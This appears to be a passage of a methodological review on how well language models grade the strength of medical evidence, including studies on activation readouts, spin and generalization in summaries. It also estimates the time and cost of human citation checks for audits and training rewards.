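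The 47 percent is well above 25 percent but slightly below the 48.5 percent that someone would get by always answering "low", which is the grade of 1,501 of the 3,093 test claims. Only two of the 22 readouts clearly beat 48.5 percent. If the readout chose each grade about as often as it occurs, it would be right 36 percent of the time by chance, and 47 percent would mean a kappa of about 0.18.

AUROC and rank correlation don't reward a constant answer, so the readout does detect something about the strength of the evidence. The stated grades, however, have almost no relation to the correct ones.

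Tayebi Arasteh also suggests using the activations to flag weakly supported claims for review. The flag had a median AUROC of 69.2 and classified 70.6 percent of claims correctly. But 72.9 percent of the test claims are graded "low" or "very low", so flagging every claim would be correct slightly more often. The flag could still help a reviewer with limited time decide which claims to check first.

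### Problems with the answer key

The answer key measures the strength of evidence badly. About 96 percent of the graded claims come from Trialstreamer, a database in which software extracts findings from trial reports and estimates the probability that each trial has a low risk of bias. Tayebi Arasteh ranked the trials by this estimate and graded the top quarter "moderate", the middle half "low" and the bottom quarter "very low". Even if every trial were excellent, a quarter of these claims would still be graded "very low". The grades also describe single trials rather than all the evidence on a question, and they are based on another piece of software's estimates rather than reviewers' judgments.

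The models saw only the claim, not the study behind it. One example from Trialstreamer is "Polished surfaces showed insignificantly higher surface roughness than glazed surfaces". An experienced reviewer couldn't grade that sentence without finding the trial, let alone tell which quarter of the database it belongs to. The evaluation had no human graders, so it can't show whether people would have done better than 22 percent.

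Of the 513 claims graded "high", 395 come from the catalogue of medical reversals by Herrera-Perez and colleagues. These claims are supposed to state what doctors believed before a trial proved them wrong, but the example that Tayebi Arasteh prints in full instead describes a trial's result. It reports that lockable pesticide containers did not reduce self-poisoning in Sri Lanka and calls this a reversal. The key grades this text "high" and labels it false, although the text is presumably true and the grade belongs to the opposite belief, that the containers reduce self-poisoning.

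Reversals are also easy to recognize by their length, since their median is 130 words, compared with 22 for Trialstreamer claims. This probably raises the average AUROC. If the readout identified "high" claims perfectly, the other three grades would need to average only about 62 for the overall average to reach 71.8. Within a single source, where style differs less, the median AUROC was 59.9.

The key also converts official recommendations to grades inconsistently. Besides wrongly grading all of the U.S. Preventive Services Task Force's D recommendations "very low" whatever their certainty, it converts that panel's "insufficient evidence" to "very low" but the same verdict from the Community Preventive Services Task Force to "low". These two panels supply too few claims to change the overall accuracy much. The mapping matters more in another test, where Tayebi Arasteh trained the readout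 on two of the three grading systems and tested it on the third. The readout scored 52.0, about chance. This may be partly because "very low" means different things in the three systems, and 19 of the U.S. Preventive Services Task Force's 68 "very low" claims are really D recommendations.

### What the readout detects

The readout mostly detects vocabulary. A classifier that weighted only the words and letter sequences in each claim reached an AUROC of 78.9, higher than the readout from any model. Adding the activations from any of the 22 models didn't improve this classifier. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, had the best readout, and the reasoning models had the worst. One would expect the opposite if the readout measured medical understanding.

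Tayebi Arasteh acknowledges that the signal is largely lexical but still concludes that models contain information about evidence strength that doesn't appear in their answers. The comparison behind this conclusion favours the readout, which was trained on thousands of claims graded by the same rules. The models got at most eight examples, and because these were balanced, the models couldn't learn from them that "low" was the most common grade. A person who had never seen the rules would have the same disadvantage.

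The study also excludes models that gave one grade more than 80 percent of the time or gave no readable grade for at least half of the claims. Six models failed one of these tests when given no examples. Tayebi Arasteh says excluding them makes the reported gap conservative, but a model that always answered "low" would have been excluded even though it would have been right 48.5 percent of the time.

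Another experiment suggests that models represent strength of evidence separately from truth, but the sources of the claims may explain the result. The experiment used a smaller set of claims in which "high" and "low" claims were equally likely to be true. A direction in the activations that tracked the grade predicted truth no better than chance. However, nearly all the "low" claims came from one source and the "high" claims from two others, so the direction may have tracked the source instead of the grade. This would also explain why the readout distinguished the two grades almost perfectly, at 99.9.

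The study indicates that when one of these open models grades a claim without seeing the trials behind it, the grade is nearly worthless as a guide to the evidence. The study didn't test leading commercial models or give any model the trials to read, so it doesn't show how well models would do in either case.

### Reaching the same conclusion as a Cochrane review

In *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025) turned findings from 100 Cochrane reviews into 284 questions, such as whether closing a hole in the heart with a device prevents more strokes than drugs do. They gave models each question along with the studies that the reviewers had used, and the models had to choose one of five answers: higher, lower, no difference, uncertain effect, or insufficient data. "Uncertain effect" meant that the reviewers had analysed the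 data but couldn't reach a definite conclusion.

DeepSeek V3, the most accurate of the 24 models, matched the reviewers on 62.4 percent of questions (confidence interval 56 to 68 percent). Always answering "no difference" would have matched them on about a third. Larger models and reasoning models were not consistently better, and further training on medical text lowered accuracy.

Models agreed with the reviewers more often when the reviewers had graded the evidence higher. Polzak and colleagues interpret this as a lack of scepticism towards weak studies. For example, given three small trials that all favour a drug, a model might answer "higher" when the Cochrane reviewers thought the trials too biased to support any conclusion. A chatbot that made this kind of mistake would write "strong evidence" when "very uncertain" was correct.

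The models may not have had enough information to be sceptical, though. Only 114 of the 329 articles were available in full, and the models read abstracts of the rest. Polzak and colleagues made sure that the studies reported enough numbers to estimate the effect, but not that they gave enough detail to judge risk of bias. Reviewers often can't find that detail even in the full report. Matching a reviewer's conclusion is also harder when the evidence is weak, because another reviewer might reasonably have chosen "no difference" instead of "uncertain effect".

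Accuracy was also higher when more of the individual studies agreed with the review's conclusion. This seems plausible, since a model has to weigh conflicting trials instead of repeating their findings. But a study counted as agreeing if DeepSeek V3, given only that study, answered the question the same way the review did. Some questions may therefore show high agreement mainly because their studies are easy for a language model to read.

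### Overstating what a study found

A model can also overstate the evidence from a single paper. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They counted a conclusion as generalized if it did any of the following:

- It applied a result to a whole category of people or things without saying how many ("parental warmth is protective").
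- It changed the past tense to the present, so that a result from one sample sounded like a general fact.
- It turned a finding into a recommendation.

One of the original texts reported that a weekly dose of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, but had no effect on body mass index. LLaMA 3.3 70B's summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for improving blood sugar control in that group. The summary omits the doses, the comparison with a placebo and the 26-week period, and it adds a claim of safety. Under GRADE's wording, the lack of hedging also implies high certainty.

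Peters and Chin-Yee asked language models to summarize 100 medical abstracts. They also tested some of the models with a prompt that told them not to introduce inaccuracies.

| Text | Generalized conclusions, plain request | Generalized conclusions, request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20% | – |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
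| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | not tested |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| Claude 2 | 19% | not tested |

Asking for accuracy made three of these models worse and appears to have helped only Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Peters and Chin-Yee can only speculate about why. A lower temperature seems to have helped, since the odds of a generalized conclusion were 76 percent lower at a temperature of 0 than at 0.7. Temperature controls how random a model's wording is, and most chatbot users can't change it.

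Some of the headline figures are odds ratios, which makes the differences sound larger than they are. Peters and Chin-Yee describe summaries from LLaMA 3.3 70B as 39 times more likely than the abstracts to contain a generalized conclusion, but the share rose from 20 to 89 percent, making it about four and a half times as high. The models' summaries also had almost five times the odds of containing a generalized conclusion compared with expert-written summaries in NEJM Journal Watch, a digest for doctors, but this does not necessarily mean they contained one five times as often.

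Their advice to prefer Claude also rests on a small difference. They report that ChatGPT-4.5 differed significantly from the original abstracts and that Claude 3.7 Sonnet didn't. But Claude had 20 more generalized conclusions than the 100 abstracts (p = 0.064), and ChatGPT-4.5 had 21 more (p = 0.047), so the data hardly separate the two models. The case for a difference is stronger for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 2.

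A broader conclusion can still match the strength of the evidence. One of the examples changes "did not result in significantly more" extra heartbeats after coffee to "does not significantly increase" them. GRADE's wording for high certainty is in the present tense, so a summary of a large and reliable body of trials should use the present tense too. Peters and Chin-Yee deliberately didn't check whether the evidence justified each generalization. Their rates measure how often models go beyond a paper's own conclusions, and only some of those cases would misstate the strength of evidence. They tested the newer models in March 2025, so current ones may behave differently.

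### Spin in abstracts

A language model that stays close to a paper's own claims can still overstate the evidence if those claims are exaggerated. Researchers call it spin when a paper presents a treatment more favourably than its results justify, for instance by emphasizing a secondary outcome after the main one showed no significant difference. In an earlier study, about 60 percent of abstracts for trials without a statistically significant main result had spin.

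Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Web of Words*, tested 22 models on 30 cancer trial abstracts that contained spin. Researchers had earlier written a second version of each abstract without the spin and hidden the names of the treatments. One trial found no significant difference between a breast cancer drug and its comparator in how soon the disease progressed (hazard ratio 0.92, confidence interval 0.74 to 1.14). The original abstract concluded that the drug was "at least as effective" as its comparator, and the rewritten one that it was "not more effective".

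The models rated how likely the treatment was to benefit patients on a scale from 0 to 10. On average, their ratings were 3.38 points higher when the abstract contained spin. When doctors and cancer researchers answered the same question in an earlier experiment, their ratings were only 0.71 points higher with spin, a smaller difference than for any of the models. These experts also rated the trials as less rigorous when the abstract contained spin, so some of them had probably noticed it.

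Part of the difference may be due to information rather than tone, because the rewritten abstracts sometimes add results missing from the originals. In a trial of a method for detecting precancerous changes in the cervix, the original abstract emphasized women with mildly abnormal tests, in whom the new method found more cases (14.4 percent compared with 11.4). The rewritten abstract gave the result for all the women, 21.8 percent compared with 19.9, a difference that was not significant. GPT-4o Mini rated the benefit at 7 after reading the original and 3 after reading the rewritten version. The full result should change a careful reader's rating somewhat too. But the experts had the same pairs of abstracts and their ratings changed much less, so the added information can't easily explain why the models' ratings changed so much more.

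Models can often recognize spin in an abstract when asked about it. Their average accuracy was 67 percent, where guessing would give 50, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 97 percent. But even models that detected spin well rated the treatments too favourably when the prompt didn't mention it. The best remedy was to ask a model to decide whether the abstract contained spin and then rate the treatment's benefit in the same answer.

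| Prompt | Extra points for the version with spin |
|---|---|
| Rate the benefit | 3.38 |
| Rate the benefit, given the model's own earlier verdict on spin | 2.59 |
| Rate the benefit, given the correct verdict on spin | 1.94 |
| Look for spin, then rate the benefit | 1.14 |
| Human experts, no help | 0.71 |

The remedy may not work as well in other fields. Yun and colleagues repeated the test with 150 abstracts from orthopaedics, emergency medicine and obesity research, using GPT-4o to remove the spin. The average difference between ratings of the two versions was 1.99 points, smaller than in the cancer trials. Having models look for spin first reduced the difference less than it had in the cancer trials, and giving them their own earlier verdicts didn't reduce it at all. There were no human ratings for these abstracts.

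Spin can also reach patients through summaries. All 22 models wrote plain-language versions of the cancer abstracts, and three models then rated the benefit from those versions alone. Their ratings were still 2.47 to 4.32 points higher when the original abstract contained spin. Nobody tested whether human readers would respond the same way.

### Evidence that should look wrong

A careful reader might also doubt a well-written trial report because its result makes no sense. Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, tested whether models do this. They took 203 questions from the benchmark by Polzak and colleagues and replaced the treatment, in both the question and the studies, with an invented word, an unrelated drug, an object such as a bowling ball, or a dangerous substance such as mustard gas. They kept all other details the same, including the numbers.

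The nine models, which included GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, mostly gave the same answers as for the real treatments. Without the studies, they chose "uncertain" more often for the false treatments than for the real ones. Once they had the studies, this caution largely disappeared. Telling the models in the prompt to be sceptical raised the average share of "uncertain" answers by less than 13 percentage points for every model. Neither model size nor medical training made much difference.

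Some models noticed the problem and explained it away. One suggested that a "SIM card" might be a flat, possibly absorbable material. Another did object that cocaine would not form part of HIV treatment and questioned the article's reliability, but such objections were rare once models had read the studies. With dangerous substances, up to 80 percent of answers showed no sign of doubt in their reasoning. (Claude Sonnet 4.5 classified the reasoning, and people agreed with it on 90 percent of a small sample.)

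The models' behaviour is sometimes reasonable. The questions asked what the given studies showed, so a model that reports a result for an invented drug has done what it was asked. An unfamiliar name also gives little reason to doubt a trial, because new drugs often have strange names. Mo and colleagues accept that models should usually follow the evidence they receive. But if a model reported that the trials found fewer deaths with mustard gas and added that this can't be right, its answer would be just as faithful to the studies and much more useful than the result alone.

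The experiment shows that models rarely use information from their training to question a study they are given, so a chatbot that retrieves a fabricated or corrupted trial is unlikely to warn the reader. The experiment changed the treatment but not the apparent quality of the source, so it can't show whether a model would give less weight to a blog than to a medical journal, or to an unblinded trial than to a blinded one. It also left out every question to which Cochrane's answer was "uncertain effect" or "insufficient data", so all the original studies supported a definite conclusion.

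Warnings from a second model helped only a little. Mo and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash flag implausible or dangerous evidence and passed its warnings to two small open models. The small models' answers then mentioned the problem more often and were slightly more uncertain, but still tended to agree with the studies.

### Rating studies for reviewers

A model that assists reviewers has to do more than choose a conclusion. For example, it might answer RoB 2's questions about each trial or rate the five GRADE domains for an outcome. The natural test is to compare its ratings with those of trained people. Researchers have tried using language models to assess bias, according to Polzak and colleagues, but none of the experiments described above reports agreement for individual domains.

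Polzak and colleagues came fairly close to testing how well models grade evidence with a prompt that tells the model to summarize each study's design and participants and assign a grade of evidence before answering. But they scored only the final answer, so a model could assign the wrong grade and still be marked correct. The prompt also takes its definitions from grades of recommendation, which are different from ratings of certainty. Their dataset includes Cochrane's GRADE rating wherever the review's authors stated one, so comparing the model's grades with those ratings would be a fairly small addition.

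Some domains are likely to be harder for models than others, so a model that does well on randomization may still be unreliable on the overall grade. To judge indirectness, a model has to notice whom a trial studied, which is the kind of detail that models leave out of summaries. To judge imprecision, it has to read the confidence interval and ignore an optimistic conclusion, and the spin experiment suggests that many models don't. Judging publication bias requires information beyond the supplied papers.

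A test of how well a model grades evidence should report how often two people agree on the same items, because human raters often disagree about risk of bias and certainty. It should also report the score for always choosing the most common rating. If most trials in the set have a low risk of bias, a model could look accurate by answering "low risk" every time.

The direction of the errors also matters. A model that rates 40 percent of outcomes one level too high has the same accuracy as one that rates 20 percent of them too high and another 20 percent too low, but only the first consistently overstates the evidence. The studies of summaries and spin give reason to expect this kind of error.

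## Rater time and access to full texts

To check a citation properly, a rater has to read the paper, and many medical papers are behind a paywall. Tiller and colleagues, whose audit of five chatbots appeared in BMJ Open, estimate that 30 to 50 percent of published studies are free to read, according to BMJ Group's press release *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*, which gives no source for the range.

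Older measurements are lower, and they depend on what counts as open. The simplest method is to count papers with a free copy in PubMed Central, the US government's archive of full texts. PubMed itself holds only abstracts and publication details. In 2014, *Is Biblioleaks Inevitable?* counted just over 3 million free papers among the 23.6 million listed in PubMed, or about 13 percent. In 2016, *Reproducible Research Practices and Transparency across the Biomedical Literature* found that 19.2 percent of a random sample of 441 biomedical papers were free.

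Searching the whole web finds more free copies. Björk, Welling and colleagues (2010), in *Open Access to the Scientific Journal Literature*, found 8.5 percent of articles across all fields of science free on publishers' own sites, and used a search engine to find author manuscripts of another 11.9 percent. The open share was therefore 8.5 or 20.4 percent, depending on whether those manuscripts count. Kurata, Morioka and colleagues (2013), in *Remarkable Growth of Open Access in the Biomedical Field*, searched Google by hand a year after publication, which also catches papers that journals release after a delay. Open access has grown a lot since these studies, so 30 to 50 percent is a plausible but rough estimate for today.

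Chatbots seem to cite open papers more often than this. In *Evaluating a large language model's ability to answer clinicians' requests*, Blasingame, Koonce and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4 on questions that clinicians had sent to a medical library. The librarians looked for 162 of its references and found only 60, of which 35 (58 percent) were open access. In *Peer-reviewed by human experts*, 52 of the 62 citations in an AI-written review (84 percent) came from open sources, including author copies on ResearchGate and university sites. Two of these free copies were preprints that differed meaningfully from the published articles, so a rater who relies on a free copy may check the wrong version.

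Paywalls are a bigger problem for grading the evidence than for checking support. A rater can check support with only the papers that the chatbot cited, but grading the evidence also requires the trials that it left out, which are no more likely to be open access than the rest of the literature. Polzak and colleagues, for example, could get the full text of only about a third of the articles behind their Cochrane questions.

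A university library solves much of the problem of getting full texts. Blasingame and colleagues' librarians can use their medical center's journal subscriptions and order papers that it doesn't have. Patients usually can't do either, and Peng and Feng point out that patients may also lack the time or medical knowledge to check a source.

### What an abstract can settle

Abstracts are nearly always free and usually give a trial's design, size and main result, which is enough to confirm a statement like "the trial found no reduction in cancer". They often leave out rarer harms, most subgroup results, and how many people dropped out of each group and why.

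An abstract is better for confirming a statement than for refuting it. If a chatbot says that kidney stones were more common in people who took vitamin D, and the abstract of the cited trial doesn't mention kidney stones, the rater should record "cannot tell" instead of "unsupported", because the full paper may well report them.

A rater should also trust the numbers in an abstract more than its conclusion, because the conclusion may contain spin. If a chatbot repeats such a conclusion, a rater who checks only the abstract would pass the claim, even though the full paper might not support it.

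Assessing risk of bias requires the full text and often other documents. D'Souza and colleagues applied RoB 2 to full trial reports, linked articles and any published protocols. *Risk-of-bias assessment using Cochrane's revised tool for randomized trials (RoB 2)* (Crocker, Lam and colleagues, 2023) describes using the tool in a review of services that help older people stay independent, where each trial had almost four reports on average. To judge dropouts, the reviewers needed to know whether more than 5 percent of participants were missing from a result, and whether the numbers and reasons differed between groups. Papers commonly gave these details only for the trial as a whole.

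*A case study of the informative value of risk of bias* notes that even a rater with every journal subscription will sometimes find no answer and have to rate the risk as "unclear". In *Applying the Risk of Bias Tool in a Systematic Review*, Hartling, Bond and colleagues (2011) searched trial registries and Google for the protocols of 42 asthma trials. They found extra material for only five, and it changed their judgment of selective reporting in three of them. Registration has become more common since those trials, so a search today would probably find more.

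### Sources that an auditor cannot open

An auditor has to decide how to treat a citation when they can't open the source, and this choice can change the result more than the chatbot's behaviour does. Suppose an audit covers 100 claim-source pairs. The auditor can read the source for 60 of them and finds that 12 of those claims are unsupported. The other 40 sources are behind a paywall.

| Treatment of the 40 closed sources | Unsupported pairs |
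|---|---|
| Count them all as supported | 12% |
| Leave them out | 20% |
| Use the abstract, and count a statement as unsupported if the abstract doesn't contain it | 36% |
| Count them all as unsupported | 52% |

The third row assumes that 32 of the 40 closed papers support the statements that cite them, but that the abstract shows this for only 16. Leaving out closed sources gives the right answer only if closed and open sources support the chatbots' statements equally often. That is doubtful when the closed sources are mostly journal articles and the open ones are mostly web pages for patients.

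SourceCheckup, the automated checker, kept only links that returned a working page. In the preprint, Wu and colleagues found that between 3 and 7 percent of links led to sites with a paywall, depending on the model. This probably understates how often the judge lacked the full text. Between 10 and 28 percent of links led to the website that hosts both PubMed and PubMed Central, and a PubMed link has no paywall but gives the judge only an abstract. Some statements that SourceCheckup marked as unsupported may therefore have had support in the full paper.

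A dead link may have worked when the model was trained. Wu and colleagues looked up a sample of dead links in the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, which stores old copies of web pages. It had copies of between 0 and 6.5 percent of them, depending on the model, so most of the links had probably never worked. *Evaluating the Efficacy of ChatGPT as a Patient Education Tool* counted two of 30 references as hallucinated only after the links failed and extensive Google and library searches found nothing. This rule is fair but takes longer to apply.

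Other audits leave more room for error. *Evaluating the Reliability and Accuracy of an AI-Powered Search Engine* examined 3,081 links from Microsoft's Copilot and classed 72.7 percent of the sources as "unverified," a group that combined invalid links with blogs and shopping pages. *Comparison of ChatGPT-Generated Patient Information on Testicular Cancer Across Two Assessment Periods* judged web pages as they stood on the day of the review and did not systematically use archived copies. If a hospital had rewritten its page after ChatGPT answered, a supported statement could look unsupported, or the reverse.

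An audit should report closed and dead sources separately, and give the rate if all of them support their claims and the rate if none do. In the example, that range is 12 to 52 percent. If the range is too wide to be useful, getting access to more of these sources would help the auditor more than checking additional pairs.

### How long each check takes

Measured times for confirming that a reference exists are hard to find. Two minutes seems a reasonable assumption for pasting a title into PubMed and comparing the details, although a fabricated reference takes longer because the searcher tries several databases before giving up. Lotan and colleagues examined 4,979 OpenEvidence citations, about 33 per answer. At two minutes each, checking them all by hand would take 166 hours.

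The best measurement of how long it takes to check support comes from hospital records rather than research papers. For *Verifying Facts in Patient Care Documents Generated by Large Language Models* (2026), 25 clinicians spent 1,618 hours checking 13,070 statements against patients' records, or 7.4 minutes per statement. At least three clinicians reviewed each statement, according to HLTH (2026), so each clinician's verdict took at most about 2.5 minutes on average. But each patient had about 130 statements, so a clinician could learn a record once and then judge many statements against it. A rater who opens a new paper to check a single sentence doesn't have this advantage.

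In *Using Large Language Models to Address Contextual Questions in Systematic Reviews*, Hempel, Sysawang and colleagues (2026) measured how long it took to evaluate whole answers. Two raters compared answers from 2023 chatbots with published evidence reports, and used PubMed, Google and other sources to check facts that the reports didn't cover. Most answers took 10 to 30 minutes to evaluate. The slowest took 50 to 60 minutes. It contained three hallucinations, and one rater could not find the studies it cited.

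Times for risk of bias vary much more:

- With the older Cochrane tool, Hartling and colleagues' reviewers needed 8.7 minutes per trial each. Two reviewers together needed 20.5 minutes, including time to settle disagreements, and looking for a protocol added 11.7.
- With RoB 2, the four raters in Minozzi and colleagues' 2020 test averaged 28 minutes per outcome.
- Crocker and colleagues' reviewers needed 127 minutes per trial each, with a range from 32 minutes to seven hours. Including the meeting to reach agreement, a trial took two people a total of 358 minutes.

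The last figure covers between seven and eight results per trial, so it works out to 47 minutes per result. But this average is misleading for someone who needs only one result, because most of the time goes into understanding the trial. For pairs of experienced reviewers, Crocker and colleagues estimate the total time as:

minutes = 178 + 19 × number of results

A single result would therefore take about 197 minutes of staff time. Crocker and colleagues describe their review as particularly challenging because the services were complex and required both staff and participants to be involved. A trial comparing vitamin D with a placebo should be quicker to assess.

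Observational studies take even longer to assess. *The risk of bias in observational studies of exposures (ROBINS-E) tool* reports 1 to 2.5 hours per paper, and one of the reviews also needed two weeks of preparation beforehand. In *Risk of Bias in Systematic Reviews of Non-Randomized Studies*, which used the forerunner of ROBINS-I, reviewers averaged four hours per study at first and got most studies below 2.5 hours with practice. They had to consider every way people who took a drug might differ from those who didn't.

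A rater can avoid this work by using a published review, but should check that the review is sound. In *Exploring the methodological quality and risk of bias in 200 systematic reviews*, this check took a median of 51 minutes with the AMSTAR-2 checklist and 64 minutes with the ROBIS checklist.

| Task for one rater | Minutes | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm that a reference exists | 2 | Assumed |
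| Check a statement against a paper | 5 | Assumed |
| Check a statement against a patient's records | At most 2.5 | *Verifying Facts in Patient Care Documents Generated by Large Language Models* |
| Check a whole chatbot answer | Mostly 10–30 | Hempel and colleagues |
| Risk of bias in a trial, older tool | 8.7 | Hartling and colleagues |
| Risk of bias for one outcome, RoB 2 | 28 | Minozzi and colleagues (2020) |
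| Risk of bias in a trial with several results, RoB 2 | 127 | Crocker and colleagues |
| Risk of bias in an observational study | 60–150 | *The risk of bias in observational studies of exposures (ROBINS-E) tool* |
| Appraise a published review | 51 | *Exploring the methodological quality and risk of bias in 200 systematic reviews* |

Measured times for a complete GRADE rating are also hard to find, so the best available estimate adds up the times for its parts. The vitamin D claim rests on 11 trials. At 28 minutes per trial, two raters would need about 10 hours to assess risk of bias. Settling their disagreements and judging the other four reasons for lowering a grade might add another hour or two. At Crocker and colleagues' figure of 197 minutes per trial, assessing risk of bias alone would take 36 hours. Both estimates assume somebody has already found the trials and pooled their results.

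Clinicians are unlikely to check many citations during a working day. *Is it worth publishing Open Access?* cites a systematic review in which doctors had up to 1.5 clinical questions per patient and left up to 77 percent of them unanswered for lack of time and access. A Dutch doctor interviewed for *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care* (Super, Bawa and Asan, 2026) said that a chatbot saves her time because she doesn't have to search PubMed herself. Checking every citation would use up much of the time she saves.

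### A budget for 58,000 pairs

The published SourceCheckup study by Wu and colleagues covers about 58,000 claim-source pairs. If a human rater took five minutes per pair, rating them all would take about 4,800 hours. Crocker and colleagues count 142.3 working hours in an average month after leave, so one person working full time would need almost three years. Having two people rate every pair would double the total hours.

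The total falls if the rater checks whole answers. SourceCheckup compares every statement with every source separately, but a person would read each source once and look for all the statements together. If all seven models answered all 800 questions, there are 5,600 answers, with about ten statement-source pairs each. At Hempel and colleagues' usual 10 to 30 minutes per answer, checking them would take between 930 and 2,800 hours.

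None of these figures include a grade for the evidence. For simplicity, suppose each of the 800 questions needs one grade, which applies to all seven models' answers.

| Work | Time per item | Total hours |
|---|---|---|
| 58,000 pairs, one rater | 5 minutes, assumed | 4,800 |
| 58,000 pairs, two raters | 5 minutes each, assumed | 9,700 |
| 58,000 pairs, one rater | 2.5 minutes, measured on patients' records | 2,400 |
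| 5,600 answers, one rater | 10–30 minutes, measured on chatbot answers | 930–2,800 |
| 800 grades taken from published reviews, one rater | 51 minutes to appraise the review, measured | 680 |
| 800 grades based on 11 trials each, two raters | 28 minutes per trial each, measured | 8,200 |
| 800 new reviews | 126 hours, measured on one review | 101,000 |

The last row uses a time from *The Impact of Systematic Review Automation Tools on Methodological Quality*, in which a team working by hand took about 126 hours to draft most of a systematic review. Commissioning 800 reviews to audit a chatbot is unrealistic, but the row shows how much work a published grade saves. If just 20 of the 800 questions had no published review, they would take 2,520 hours at that rate, far more than appraising existing reviews for the other 780.

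The dollar cost is less certain because there are few public figures for what physicians earn on rating projects. Super and colleagues gave US doctors a $30 gift card for interviews that averaged 32 minutes, or about $56 an hour, but the card was a token of thanks and the team recruited several of the doctors through its contacts. At an assumed $100 an hour, having one physician judge every pair would cost about $480,000.

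### Why a sample is enough for an audit but not for training

An auditor doesn't need to check all 58,000 pairs to estimate how many are unsupported. For a random sample of n pairs, the margin of error at 95 percent confidence is approximately:

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

If 30 percent of pairs are unsupported, a sample of 400 pairs gives a margin of error of 4.5 percentage points. Rating the sample takes 33 hours at five minutes per pair. A sample of 400 would work about as well for a full set of 58 million pairs as for one of 58,000. Halving the margin of error requires four times as many pairs.

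The pairs should come from many different answers, because an answer with one bad source may have several unsupported statements. Checking all ten pairs in each of 40 answers gives the rater fewer sources to open, but if the correlation between pairs in the same answer is 0.3, the margin of error for those 400 pairs grows from 4.5 to 8.6 percentage points. A larger sample does not correct for raters who repeat the same mistake or for sources that nobody can open.

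The average isn't enough for training, because in reinforcement learning the model learns from differences between the scores of its answers. An audit may show that 30 percent of pairs are unsupported, but it doesn't identify which unchecked answers contain them. If the developer gave every answer a score of 0.7, training wouldn't favor well-supported answers over badly supported ones.

The developer could train only on answers that raters have checked, but the number of checks would limit how much the model can learn. Suppose a training run scores 100,000 answers with ten pairs each. At five minutes per pair, the checks would take 83,000 hours, which is a year of full-time work for about 49 people. The model also keeps producing new answers as it changes, so the raters can't finish the work before training starts.

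A developer could avoid most of these checks by paying for, say, 10,000 verdicts and training a reward model on them to score everything else. But a reward model that sees only the answer, without the cited papers, can't check whether the papers support it. Its score can only reflect the wording, the topic and what it learned about the literature in training. Checking a sample can therefore keep the cost of an audit low, but a reliable training reward would still be expensive.

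### Ways to lower the cost

The chatbot could quote the passage that supports each statement, or software could find it. Vladika and colleagues designed their fact-checker partly so that people can trace each statement back to its source. If reading a quoted passage takes one minute and is enough to judge 70 percent of pairs, and the rater spends five more minutes on each of the others, the average is 2.5 minutes per pair. That halves the budget for 58,000 pairs to about 2,400 hours. But an accurate passage can still mislead, for instance if readers learn only in the next paragraph that the effect disappeared after a year. Raters should therefore read the full source for a random share of the pairs that pass.

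In triage, an automated judge screens all the pairs and people check only the ones it flags. With the error rates used earlier, where 100 of 1,000 pairs are unsupported and the judge catches half of them, it flags 59 pairs. People could check those in about five hours instead of 83, but the judge would miss 50 unsupported pairs. An auditor can correct the count of unsupported pairs by also checking 200 of the pairs the judge passed, about 11 of which should be unsupported. A developer can't correct a training reward this way, because the model would still get credit for the missed pairs that nobody checked.

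In at least some tests, software saved little time in assessing risk of bias. *Automation of systematic reviews of biomedical literature* describes two tests of RobotReviewer, a program that suggests ratings for the older Cochrane tool and extracts the sentences behind them. In one test, it cut the time per trial from 824 to 755 seconds, or 8 percent. In the other, it took 495 seconds compared with 5,340 by hand, but it covered four areas of bias while the people covered seven.

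Simpler rating scales are also quicker, but they don't measure the same thing. *Risk of bias versus quality assessment of randomised controlled trials* reports 2.0 minutes per trial for two simple approaches together, compared with 8.8 for the older Cochrane tool. In Hartling and colleagues' asthma review, 95 of 107 trials were rated good quality on the simple Jadad scale, but none were rated low risk with the Cochrane tool. Much of the difference came from how the reviewers treated industry funding, but even when they ignored funding, only three trials were low risk.

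Caching, or storing a verdict for later use, works best for papers that many answers cite. By Crocker and colleagues' formula, assessing five results from one trial together takes 273 minutes, compared with 985 if each assessment starts from the beginning. D'Souza and colleagues could reuse their judgment about randomization for every result in a trial, and some of their information about departures from the intended treatment, but they had to assess missing data, measurement and selective reporting separately for each result. A cache should therefore store the result and the date along with the verdict, since a single label such as "good trial" would often be wrong.

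Raters can also save time by focusing on the most important claims. Cochrane advises review authors to use RoB 2 for the key outcomes in their summary tables, not for every outcome in every study. In a chatbot's answer about vitamin D, a claim that the vitamin prevents cancer matters far more than the explanation of what it is.

A rater checking the word "strong" can save time by starting with the study designs and the pooled confidence interval, which take a few minutes to read in a published review. If the interval is too wide for high certainty, the claim fails and the rater doesn't need to spend ten hours on risk of bias. This shortcut works for a yes-or-no verdict on "strong evidence", but it doesn't establish whether the correct grade is moderate, low or very low, so it is less useful for a reward that depends on the exact grade.

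Specialists could review only the cases on which generalists disagree. In Blasingame and colleagues' study, two librarians rated each of GPT-4's answers against the library's own summaries and agreed on 182 of 216. A third reviewer with medical knowledge decided the other 34 (16 percent). If two generalists at $40 an hour spend five minutes each on a claim-citation pair, and a specialist at $150 an hour spends ten minutes on each dispute, the same share of disputes would put the cost at about $10.60 per pair, compared with $25 for two specialists at five minutes each. These rates and times are assumptions.

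This saving would be smaller for grades. In one of Hartling and colleagues' reviews, experienced reviewers agreed on only 58 percent of overall GRADE ratings. At that rate, a specialist would have to decide the other 42 percent, and each decision would take much longer than ten minutes. Specialists would also never see the cases where both generalists make the same mistake. Sending them a small random sample of the agreed cases would at least show how often that happens.

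## What raters prefer when they do not open the sources

Raters who lack the time or access to read the cited papers have to choose between answers on other grounds. They may use their own knowledge of the subject, or they may just prefer an answer that sounds confident and has many references. The most direct evidence on how physicians rate such answers comes from a small study at an Israeli hospital.

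### Physicians' ratings and the quality of citations

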